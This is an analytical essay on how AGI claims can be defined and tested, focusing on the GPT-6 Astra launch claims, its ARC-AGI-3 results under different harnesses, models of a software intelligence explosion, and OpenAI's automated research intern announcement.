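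On 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. His estimate the previous December was 50%. If the forecast requires a completed test, and the search takes six months, the searchers must have the system by the middle of 2027. If it requires only that such a system exist, people may not know whether he was right until well into 2028.

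### Human level, compared with whom?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level" can't define anything because people differ so much in ability, schooling, culture and access to tools that there is no standard human to measure against.

The choice of people to compare a system with can greatly change its score. Suppose one adult in ten can read French, and a system reads it as well as the median French reader. The system is at the 95th percentile of all adults but the 50th percentile of those with the skill. It would look outstanding by Google DeepMind's 2026 baseline and average by its 2023 baseline.

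Examiners can deal with this by naming the group, as Burnell and colleagues do. Their choice is somewhat arbitrary, as is a gain of 1 in a tokamak, but it is much more specific than "a well-educated adult" and lets two teams recruit similar samples.

Majumdar's second point is that people aren't general either. They are good at the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for and bad at, for example, arithmetic with very large numbers. He concludes that generality exists only relative to a stated set of tasks. In his notation, the generality of a system A with a budget B of time, computing and other resources is

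$$G_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\big],$$

its average performance Π on tasks τ drawn from a distribution μ. A distribution here is just a list of tasks with a weight for each. Without μ, the formula has no value.

GPT-5's total score depends heavily on the weights. It would be 68% if knowledge, literacy and mathematics together made up half of the total, and 32% if memory storage alone did. The choice of criteria can also determine whether a system counts as general AI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that GPT-6 Astra meets the consultancy's definition of "competent AGI", which requires effective work within one domain under close supervision. Forrester wrote down its criteria a year in advance, which is to its credit, but most other people would call a system that works in one domain narrow.

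Legg ran into the same dependence when he tried to avoid human standards altogether. In his early research he defined intelligence as performance across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. An environment's simplicity depends on the length of the shortest program that describes it, which depends on the computer that runs the program. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe on one machine might take 20 on another, which would cut its weight by a factor of about a thousand. No machine is the right one for everybody. Legg told Patel that he therefore came to prefer human abilities in a human environment as the reference, because people know that kind of intelligence is possible and powerful.

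Majumdar goes further and argues that an arbitrarily small change in the tasks can turn AGI into non-AGI. Whether this is worrying depends on the kind of change. If examiners replace 1% of the tasks, a system's success rate can change by at most one percentage point, so only a system within a point of the pass mark could go from passing to failing. Any test with a pass mark has that problem. Slightly rewording every task is a real danger, because it could in principle make a system fail all of them. Examiners can check for this by using several versions of each task.

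He also argues that no computer program could reliably certify AGI, based on results in logic showing that no program can correctly predict the behavior of every possible program. The examiners' job is easier because they only have to judge one system, can test it on a random sample of tasks, and can accept a small chance of error. Physicists also lack a procedure for judging every conceivable fusion machine.

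The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving makes a more general reply to complaints that AGI is poorly defined: a goal can be vague and still be real. In the small economy described earlier, a system that could do only the desk work met OpenAI's definition by wages but not by hours. A system that can do all the desk work and nine tenths of the manual work meets it by both, with 96% of wages and 94% of hours, so the choice of measure no longer affects the result.

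The same is true of profiles. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, with no gap that months of searching can find, would satisfy nearly any sensible choice of people and weights. Irving's reply is therefore a good answer to the objection that AGI is meaningless because its edges are unclear. It is less useful for dating AGI, because a system will probably pass through the disputed range first and could stay there for years while its memory or vision lags behind its mathematics.

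## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that general AI has arrived

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that general AI had arrived with it. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, stated as fact that general AI had arrived. Neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society soon pointed out, so we have to work out what they meant before we can check their claims.

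### An era or a model

Brockman ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He told reporters that AGI's arrival "might be about this model". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him as saying "I think we're there", along with an invitation to readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified as AGI.

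Brockman had been vaguer before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He expected that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He called AGI a "blurry thing" and said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but that it had not worked out that way.

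A claim that an era has begun is hard to disprove. If examiners found that Astra couldn't do half of ordinary office work, Brockman could reply that the next model would, and that the era had begun anyway. His statement "I think we're there" is closer to a claim about a system, but it is only a statement of belief, and he didn't say what result would change his mind. When John Cockcroft said in 1958 that he was 90% certain about the source of ZETA's neutrons, he was at least answering a definite question, which a colleague settled with a cloud chamber within about two months.

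OpenAI did say that week that Astra had reached a published threshold, but the threshold was for cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

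On 6 September, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived," crediting Astra. He had already said "I think we've achieved AGI" in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, according to Fortune (2026). He was answering Fridman's question about an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and he noted that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. If AGI existed in March, it couldn't have arrived in September unless Huang had changed the definition, and he gave no definition in September.

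Nvidia had sold the chips for Astra's training and put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang was also replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre, who had called its site the birthplace of AGI. Fortune (2026) reports that a cryptocurrency executive called Huang the "most credible referee", while Gary Marcus asked whether he had a financial incentive. He clearly did, which makes him a poor choice of referee but doesn't make him wrong. An earlier version of his post gave the number of training chips as 300,000, and he was able to correct this to 100,000 because chips can be counted.

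### Replies from researchers

Within hours, Marcus wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". On launch day, Marcus had called Astra a genuine advance and said the key question was how robust its new abilities were. He expected it to do best where a computer can verify the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because Marcus helped write the ten-domain definition of AGI but judged Astra by the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, some of which look superhuman. The bet does ask for more than most people can do, but the two men chose its tasks in 2024 and the definition dates from 2025, so neither standard was a response to Astra. Using the definition wouldn't have settled the matter, because nobody appears to have published a score for Astra on it.

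Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but adults made mistakes more often than Astra did on the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues set, so a few trivial failures don't settle whether Astra is a general AI.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as it stands, and equally to avoid saying that Astra falls short.

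Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, collected three more opinions:

- Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had trained them to do.
- Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI early on, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less reading.
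- Ben Goertzel, another of those early researchers, has used Astra and finds that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. He misses a creative spark.

The three hardly disagree about what the models do. Agüera y Arcas judges them on breadth, Bach on how efficiently they learn, and Goertzel on originality. Goertzel's observation could even count in Astra's favour, since a system that can do whatever an expert asks, at the expert's own level, would be at human level by many definitions.

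### Learning a game without instructions

The most relevant evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, explains the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

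ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting actions. A program could finish many games by trying every possible move, but it would need far more actions than someone who understood the rules. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Excluding players who got stuck makes the baseline harder to beat.

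Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, using about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even once they could finish the games. Because it made that prediction before seeing the result, the failed prediction is better evidence of progress than another high score would be.

Astra's notes during play suggest how it did this. It invented a compact, code-like notation for each game. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing and the fact that the player was carrying nothing. Others listed planned moves in order or matched each control to its position on the screen. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, was delighted, but cautioned that nobody knew how well the approach would work elsewhere.

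### 62.7% or 99.9%

ARC Prize published two results for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each came from a different harness, which is the software that runs a model during a test. A language model has no access to its previous requests unless the harness includes information from them in the new one.

In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that Astra could reuse its earlier work.

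The table shows both scores and the total cost of the run at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
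| extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, maximum and high. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort. Preserved reasoning also raised scores more than extra thinking did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest setting, far above its best score without the adapter. Every adapter run also cost between a third and three fifths less, presumably because Astra didn't have to redo its reasoning.

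Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside researchers warn Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That may be true of other benchmarks, but ARC Prize attributes the gap on ARC-AGI-3 to what the model could retain from one request to the next.

There is a good case for the standard harness. It tests all models under the same conditions, so a developer can't improve a model's score by building a better harness. Everything the model carries forward is visible in its notes, whereas ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with notes alone.

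One argument for the adapter is that the human players kept their memories between moves. Making a model start again from its notes at every request is a handicap that ARC Prize didn't impose on them. ARC Prize could measure how severe it is by having people play in relays, with each person making one move and leaving notes for the next. I expect they would score much worse than a single player, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. The adapter is also closer to the product that OpenAI sells, and Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would want to test that product.

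The adapter score is therefore fairer for comparing Astra with people, and the standard score for comparing it with other companies' models. Since AGI claims compare machines with people, Brockman could reasonably cite 99.9%, provided he said which harness it came from. ARC Prize now labels and publishes both scores.

The choice of harness resembles the choice of a system boundary in fusion. The August 2021 shot at the National Ignition Facility had a gain of 0.7, 6 or 73, depending on where physicists drew the boundary, but all three numbers described the same explosion. Changing the harness, however, changes how the model plays, so Astra's two scores come from separate experiments, and no formula converts one into the other.

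In a third arrangement, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run its own programs. For one maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because its human players could not run code.

Cost comparisons between people and machines also depend on where one draws the boundary. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also estimated the energy their brains used and priced it as electricity, which came to 0.067 cents a game, about 19,000 times less. A machine could cost less than a person by the first measure and far more by the second. ARC Prize's definition requires AGI to learn as efficiently as people do, so whether a machine qualifies could depend on whether "efficiently" refers to actions,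 pay or energy.

### Why a perfect score would not be proof

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that reaching the test's top scores would not prove AGI. After testing Astra, it again said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence for AGI was not there yet.

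ARC Prize had set this limit on what ARC-AGI-3 could show in advance, so it did not change the standard after seeing the score. The limit means that the test could only count against a claim of AGI. A low score would have shown that a system couldn't learn simple new games as people do, while a high score removes only that objection. A test of scientific breakeven can confirm a claim as well as refute it, since a gain of 1.1 passes and a gain of 0.9 fails.

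ARC Prize also replaces its tests as AI improves, and is already considering what the next one should measure. This is sensible for research, because a test that every model passes is useless, but a milestone has to stay fixed.

### What Astra did and what other models did

A week after the launch, the AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. The Society's direct evidence was ARC-AGI-3 and a set of benchmark results. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it had only results from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. Modern AI may pass this test too easily, since developers can't explain much of what their models do. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions. Some older proposals, such as the coffee test, need a robot, so Astra could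 not take them by itself.

Like JT-60U's "equivalent" gain, the expectation that a newer model can do what an older one did is reasonable but still a forecast. Someone could give Astra a Turing test in a few weeks for very little money, so there is no need to rely on GPT-4.5's result.

Evidence can also come from a stronger model. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The problem asks whether the equations for flowing water and air always have well-behaved solutions in three dimensions. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. On 10 September the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny.

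The AGI Society is right that abilities shown by several systems don't all belong to Astra. If the proof holds up, it is good evidence for Brockman's claim about an era, which covers whatever OpenAI was building at the time. But Huang's statement credited Astra, so only the formal verification counts toward it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "systems", in the plural, but doesn't specify whether their abilities may be added together.

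Astra's share still bears on the bet between Marcus and Brundage, one of whose ten tasks is to turn published proofs into a form a computer can check. One formal proof is well short of the 20 they later proposed as a standard, but it suggests the task is within reach.

The internal model also makes it harder to put a date on AGI. If OpenAI already had a stronger system in early September, then 3 September was the day customers began to get access to Astra, and we can infer little from it about when the company first had a given ability. The National Ignition Facility's milestone, by contrast, is dated to the shot itself, which took place eight days before the press conference.

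### Astra at work

The Next Web attributes the phrase "generally smarter than humans" to OpenAI's charter, but the charter defines general AI in terms of "most economically valuable work". That definition is also the better standard for judging Astra, because it at least refers to something people could observe.

In an OpenAI launch video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI says Astra can also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return from a wage statement. Brockman stressed that it often moves through spreadsheets, forms and web pages at superhuman speed. These examples show that Astra can do such tasks at least once, but they provide little evidence of how often it succeeds or whether an accountant would have done the tax return better.

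The AGI Society lists Astra's success rates on several benchmarks. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, in which it has to operate a computer. It scored lower on three other tests of AI agents: 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

These scores can't show whether Astra outperforms people, because they come without human scores on the same tasks. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would be better than human if professionals succeeded at 30% of the tasks, while its 72.6% on OSWorld would be much worse if they succeeded at 90%. The benchmark designers also choose difficult tasks, so the scores probably understate how well Astra would do ordinary office work.

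Real jobs add another difficulty, because tasks depend on one another. Suppose a job consists of ten steps, Astra gets each one right 72.6% of the time, and nobody corrects its mistakes. It would complete the job correctly about 4% of the time (0.726<sup>10</sup>). Having a person check every step could greatly improve the result, but the system would then hardly be "highly autonomous", as the charter describes.

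All these tests take place on a computer, but much paid work does not. In the small economy described earlier, desk work earns 62% of wages. A system that can do no manual work would have to outperform people at about 81% of desk work, measured by wages, to reach half of all work. It could not reach half if work were measured by hours, because desk work takes up less than half of the hours.

A direct test would be slow but feasible. Researchers could draw a random sample of real assignments from across the economy, giving each dollar of wages the same chance of selection. Astra and an experienced worker would do each assignment with the same tools and deadline, and judges would compare the results without knowing which was which. If Astra outperformed people at 60% of all work, a sample of about 150 assignments would have roughly an 80% chance of showing that the true share was above half.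 The researchers would have to decide in advance how much human help to allow and how to weigh quality against cost. They should count physical assignments as losses if Astra couldn't attempt them.

Neither OpenAI nor the AGI Society presented such a study, so the claim is unproven by the charter's standard. Based on these figures, I doubt it was true in September, mainly because of physical work. For work done entirely on a computer, the published numbers are consistent with the claim being either true or false.

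### A procedure for judging the claim

Three months before the release, Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, had proposed a way to examine claims like these. It doesn't offer another definition of AGI. It rates existing definitions by how well they would let independent people reach a verdict. Each gets a low, partial or high rating on five criteria:

- **Operationalizability:** can competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome?
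- **Generality:** does it require breadth across areas chosen beforehand, or success in situations the system was not prepared for?
- **Autonomy:** does it state whether the system must set its own goals, or whether answering prompts is enough?
- **Reference standard:** does it specify whom or what to compare the system with?
- **Stability:** does the same rule keep the same meaning over time, without changes after the results are known?

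A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones refuses to combine any of this into a total, to avoid hiding the disagreements.

OpenAI's charter definition gets a partial rating on all five criteria, which is consistent with the gaps found earlier by asking what a fusion milestone would need. But the three-level scale is rather coarse, and OpenAI can't tell from five identical ratings which fault to fix first.

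Aguilera Briones then tested a typical claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The table gives the verdicts for systems from 2024 and 2025, and adds those the same approach would give for Astra, based on evidence as of September 2026.

| What the definition measures | Example | Systems of 2024–2025 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | popular claims of arrival | yes, if one accepts the tasks | yes, if one accepts the tasks |
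| Paid work | OpenAI's charter | undecided | undecided |
| Level of skill and breadth | Google DeepMind's levels | no, only "emerging" | undecided without agreed tests |
| Profile of mental abilities | the ten-domain definition | no | undecided without a score |
| Efficiency of learning | ARC-AGI | no | objection largely gone, but no certificate |

The last row changed most. Aguilera Briones could point out that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, even though people found them easy. Astra now learns the games in ARC-AGI-2's successor with fewer actions than people need. This new evidence removes one of the two main objections to the older claim, although the paper is right that evidence alone can't settle which definition to use.

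Astra's result also exposes a weakness in the ratings. Aguilera Briones gives the ARC-AGI approach a high mark for operationalizability because it comes with a concrete test. Astra scored 99.9% on that test, and the people who run it said, correctly, that this did not establish AGI. The definition covers any skill a person can acquire, and the test's games cover only a small part of that. The approach deserves only a partial mark, because its test can rule out AGI but can't confirm it.

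In September, OpenAI judged a system it sells against its own charter's definition, which it can revise when it likes. Its president gave the verdict, and no outside body had to confirm it, since the contract clause that once made AGI matter to Microsoft had been removed in April. Huang gave no definition to audit, and he had an interest in the claim. ARC Prize is more independent, but it also writes the test, runs it and decides what a score means.

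The proposal has not been properly tested. One person chose the definitions, set the criteria and did all the scoring, and nobody has checked whether other people would give the same ratings. Aguilera Briones admits this and discloses that adoption of the framework would help the author's career. The framework can show what someone claiming AGI has left out, which the paper lists as the definition, the people used for comparison, the range of tasks and the rule for certifying success. It was not designed to determine whether a particular system is AGI.

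Brockman could have supplied all four in one sentence that people could check. For example, he could have said that GPT-6 Astra, working alone with its standard tools, outperforms experienced workers at more than half of American paid work, measured by wages, and that a named outside group would test this on 150 randomly drawn assignments.

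## AI that does AI research as a counterpart to ignition

If GPT-6 Astra did outperform people at half of all paid work, the 50% mark would be an arbitrary threshold, like breakeven in a tokamak, because nothing about the system would change there. Ignition in the physical sense is different because past that point the fuel keeps itself hot without the heaters. AI may have a similar point, since AI systems can do research on AI. A better system could help build its successor sooner, and that successor could help build the next one sooner still. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and a runaway version of it an intelligence explosion.

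*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automated AI research, describes disagreement among experts about whether this automation has started. Some observers take the present use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps with rapid acceleration. Others regard it as a mundane extension of the software researchers already used.

### Doublings that get shorter or longer

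In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought sets out a simple model of the feedback. It starts from the day when AI can do every AI research task that a remote worker could do, and assumes that the amount of computing hardware stays fixed from then on. Progress can then come only from software, which here means everything except the hardware: training methods, data, the design of the model and the harness around it.

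Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the ideas in two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. The easy ideas are gone, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last.

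If ideas run out more slowly, the second doubling might take only three papers. Two researchers would write them in a month and a half, and the next doubling would be shorter still. The lengths of the doublings add up to a finite total, so the model gives infinite progress after eight months, though in reality something would stop the growth earlier.

The general version needs one number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. If S is the level of software and R is that total, then S is proportional to R<sup>r</sup>. Doubling S means multiplying R by 2<sup>1/r</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much research as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. The time for each doubling, relative to the last, is therefore

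$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r - 1}.$$

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month. Five doublings make the software 32 times better.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 31 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 months |
| 1.3 | 0.85 | 3.7 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.4 months |

At r = 1, research gets harder exactly as fast as the AI workforce grows, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. Below 1, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce and progress slows. Above 1, the workforce grows faster and each doubling takes less time than the last. At r = 1.3, infinitely many doublings take less than seven months in the model.

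This dividing line resembles ignition because the process behaves differently on each side of it. But a plasma loses heat, while training methods aren't lost once they are discovered. So although an unignited plasma cools when the operators switch off the heaters, fully automated research at r = 0.7 would keep making progress without people, only more and more slowly. Even so, a 32-fold improvement in ten months is fast. Forethought thinks it might be similar to the recent yearly improvement in leading systems, which also benefited from more and better chips.

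Ignition makes outside heating unnecessary and lets the temperature run away at the same time. In AI research, the equivalent changes are separate events. People could become unnecessary while progress slows down, and progress is unlikely to run away while people are essential. If people have to do a tenth of the work themselves and can't reorganise it, research can go at most ten times faster, however good the AI is at the rest.

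The value of r would also change over time. Forethought expects it to fall to zero eventually, because there must be a limit to what a given set of chips can do, but nobody knows how far that limit is above the abilities of the first fully automated researchers. An intelligence explosion would end when r dropped below 1, somewhat as a burning fusion capsule goes out when its fuel flies apart.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* separates r from the initial speed-up, which is how much faster research goes when AI first takes it over. A laboratory could report research going five times faster and still have an r below 1, or it could have an r above 1 and see little change at first.

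### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from historical data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the human effort behind it grew. Epoch AI's central estimate for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for learning from limited data in trial-and-error training, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

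Forethought raises its estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out some kinds of improvement, such as new abilities. It then lowers it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and at the top, about 0.7 times as long. The adjustments are rough guesses, and the range is too wide to show whether doublings would get faster or slower. Forethought concludes only that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody prevents it.

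The allowance for hardware is the most disputed part. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers a model in which computing counts for two thirds of research input and labour for one third. If computing is fixed, twice as many researchers produce only 2<sup>1/3</sup> times as much research, or 26% more. Each doubling of software then takes

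$$2^{\,1/r - 1/3}$$

times as long as the last, which moves the dividing line from r = 1 to r = 3. With the image-recognition value of 1.4, each doubling would be 30% longer than the one before, instead of 18% shorter. The article concludes that this bottleneck puts the effective returns below 1.

Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling in efficiency halves that compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Research input then doubles along with software efficiency, and the dividing line returns to r = 1. So the disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. A fixed set of chips can run more and more experiments if small models are good enough for testing ideas, but the savings disappear if researchers have to test on models near full size and full size keeps growing.

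There is some evidence that small experiments can be informative about much larger models. OpenAI predicted several properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But past researchers kept getting more computing power, and they may have made many of their discoveries only because each increase in scale made new ideas easy to find. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers computing budgets of randomly chosen sizes, which would directly measure how computing power affects their progress.

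Training time is another limit, because the most powerful models take months to train. If every generation took two months and was at most four times better than the last, progress could not exceed fourfold every two months, whatever the value of r. That would still be about 4,000-fold in a year, but progress would not accelerate. Forethought answers that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, might cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for making the model bigger. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it, though this depends on every run being shorter than the last.

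### One laboratory and two accounts of its progress

No company has AI that can do all its research, so the available evidence is about partial automation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article also links self-improvement to a faster release schedule.

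These statements conflict less than they seem to. The News International describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve the next systems. A good debugging tool would fit that description even if it didn't speed up overall progress. A company can also release models more often without making faster progress, if each model is a smaller improvement.

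A steady pace doesn't show that AI contributed nothing, either. Suppose a laboratory's models gain ten points on some test every year. If research is getting harder and the laboratory would have gained only eight points without AI, then AI has made it 25% faster. But the scores would be the same if AI had made no difference, so measuring its contribution requires estimating how fast the laboratory would have progressed without it. Google's report is the better evidence about total progress, because its finding covers AI research from end to end, whereas Kavukcuoglu was giving his opinion in an interview.

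Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research means comparing the actual pace with an estimate of what the pace would have been without AI. Physicists can calculate scientific gain in fusion without estimating what the plasma would have done otherwise. Establishing ignition takes more inference, as the argument about the National Ignition Facility showed, but the quantities used still come from one shot.

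To isolate the heating by alpha particles, the JET team could change the fuel mixture, run the machine again and compare the results. An AI laboratory can't repeat its 2026 research without AI, but it can give AI to only some of its researchers and compare their progress with that of the others.

### Trials in place of impressions

The best-known trial of this kind tested programmers rather than AI researchers. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, published it in 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it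 by 20%.

AI has improved a lot since then, so the 19% can't be used to estimate the effect of current systems. The difference between what the developers believed and what the researchers measured is still relevant, because many claims about faster AI research rest on the impressions of people who use AI all day. A laboratory that repeated the trial now might have trouble finding researchers willing to work without their agents. The trial would also measure only individual tasks. If everyone wrote code twice as fast but then waited for the same chips, the laboratory as a whole might hardly speed up.

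Epoch AI has tested another part of the process, whether AI can find a new method for itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) had agents try to match an invention from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The invention was a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, even with thousands of dollars of computing time.

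This is good evidence that the agents could not replace the people who wrote that paper, but weaker evidence about how they compare with researchers in general. The paper was chosen after it had succeeded, and most researchers given the same problem and budget would probably have fallen short of it too. Testing a group of people under the same conditions would show by how much. These early results also cover only one invention, so an agent might do much better or worse on another.

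Acceleration would in one way be easier to establish than a speed-up, because it requires no comparison with a hypothetical laboratory without AI. Someone could measure successive doublings of software efficiency, with hardware and staff held constant or corrected for, and see whether they were getting shorter. But the measurements are imprecise. Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. If doublings began at eight months and each took 0.85 times as long as the last, they would stay within that range for about 20 months. Forethought recommends that companies measure software progress continuously and disclose it to trusted outsiders, to improve the chance that someone notices an acceleration.

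### OpenAI's intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). In March 2026, Heaven wrote that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days (*OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, 2026).

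On 6 September 2026, three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". Altman repeated the claim at a conference later that month (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026).

| Date | Due in September 2026 | Due in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | an "intern-level AI research assistant" | "a legitimate AI researcher" |
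| March 2026 | an "autonomous AI research intern" for tasks of a few days | a full research system made of many agents |
| September 2026 | a system for well-defined tasks "under human direction", including some of a few days | an automated researcher that can work under human supervision |

OpenAI deserves credit for setting a date and for giving a rough task size at least six months ahead. People outside the company can also understand the length of a task. But by the time OpenAI declared success, the wording of the goal had changed from "autonomous" to "under human direction". The change may be innocent, since human interns also take direction, but it makes the goal easier to meet.

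The definition also sets no required success rate. Read literally, it counts a system as an intern if it completes one task of a few days, even if it fails the next twenty. OpenAI chose the tasks, took the measurements and announced the result. This is an improvement on Brockman's claim about AGI, which had even less to check, but nobody outside the company could have shown that it had missed the date.

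Fortune calls the post's picture of automation inside a leading company unusually detailed. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since records began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown a great deal. One internal help channel had become quieter, apparently because agents were answering the questions.

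The most quoted figure is that the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This measures how long agents ran, although Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that it may sound like three extra researchers for each person. Eight hours spent on a useless idea add as much to the total as eight hours spent finding a better training method. In fusion terms, the figure is more like the electricity a laser draws than the energy its target releases.

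Success at tasks would be a better measure, and OpenAI reports that it generally rose between January and July, as judged by an AI classifier. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, which is much less than the few days in the definition. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

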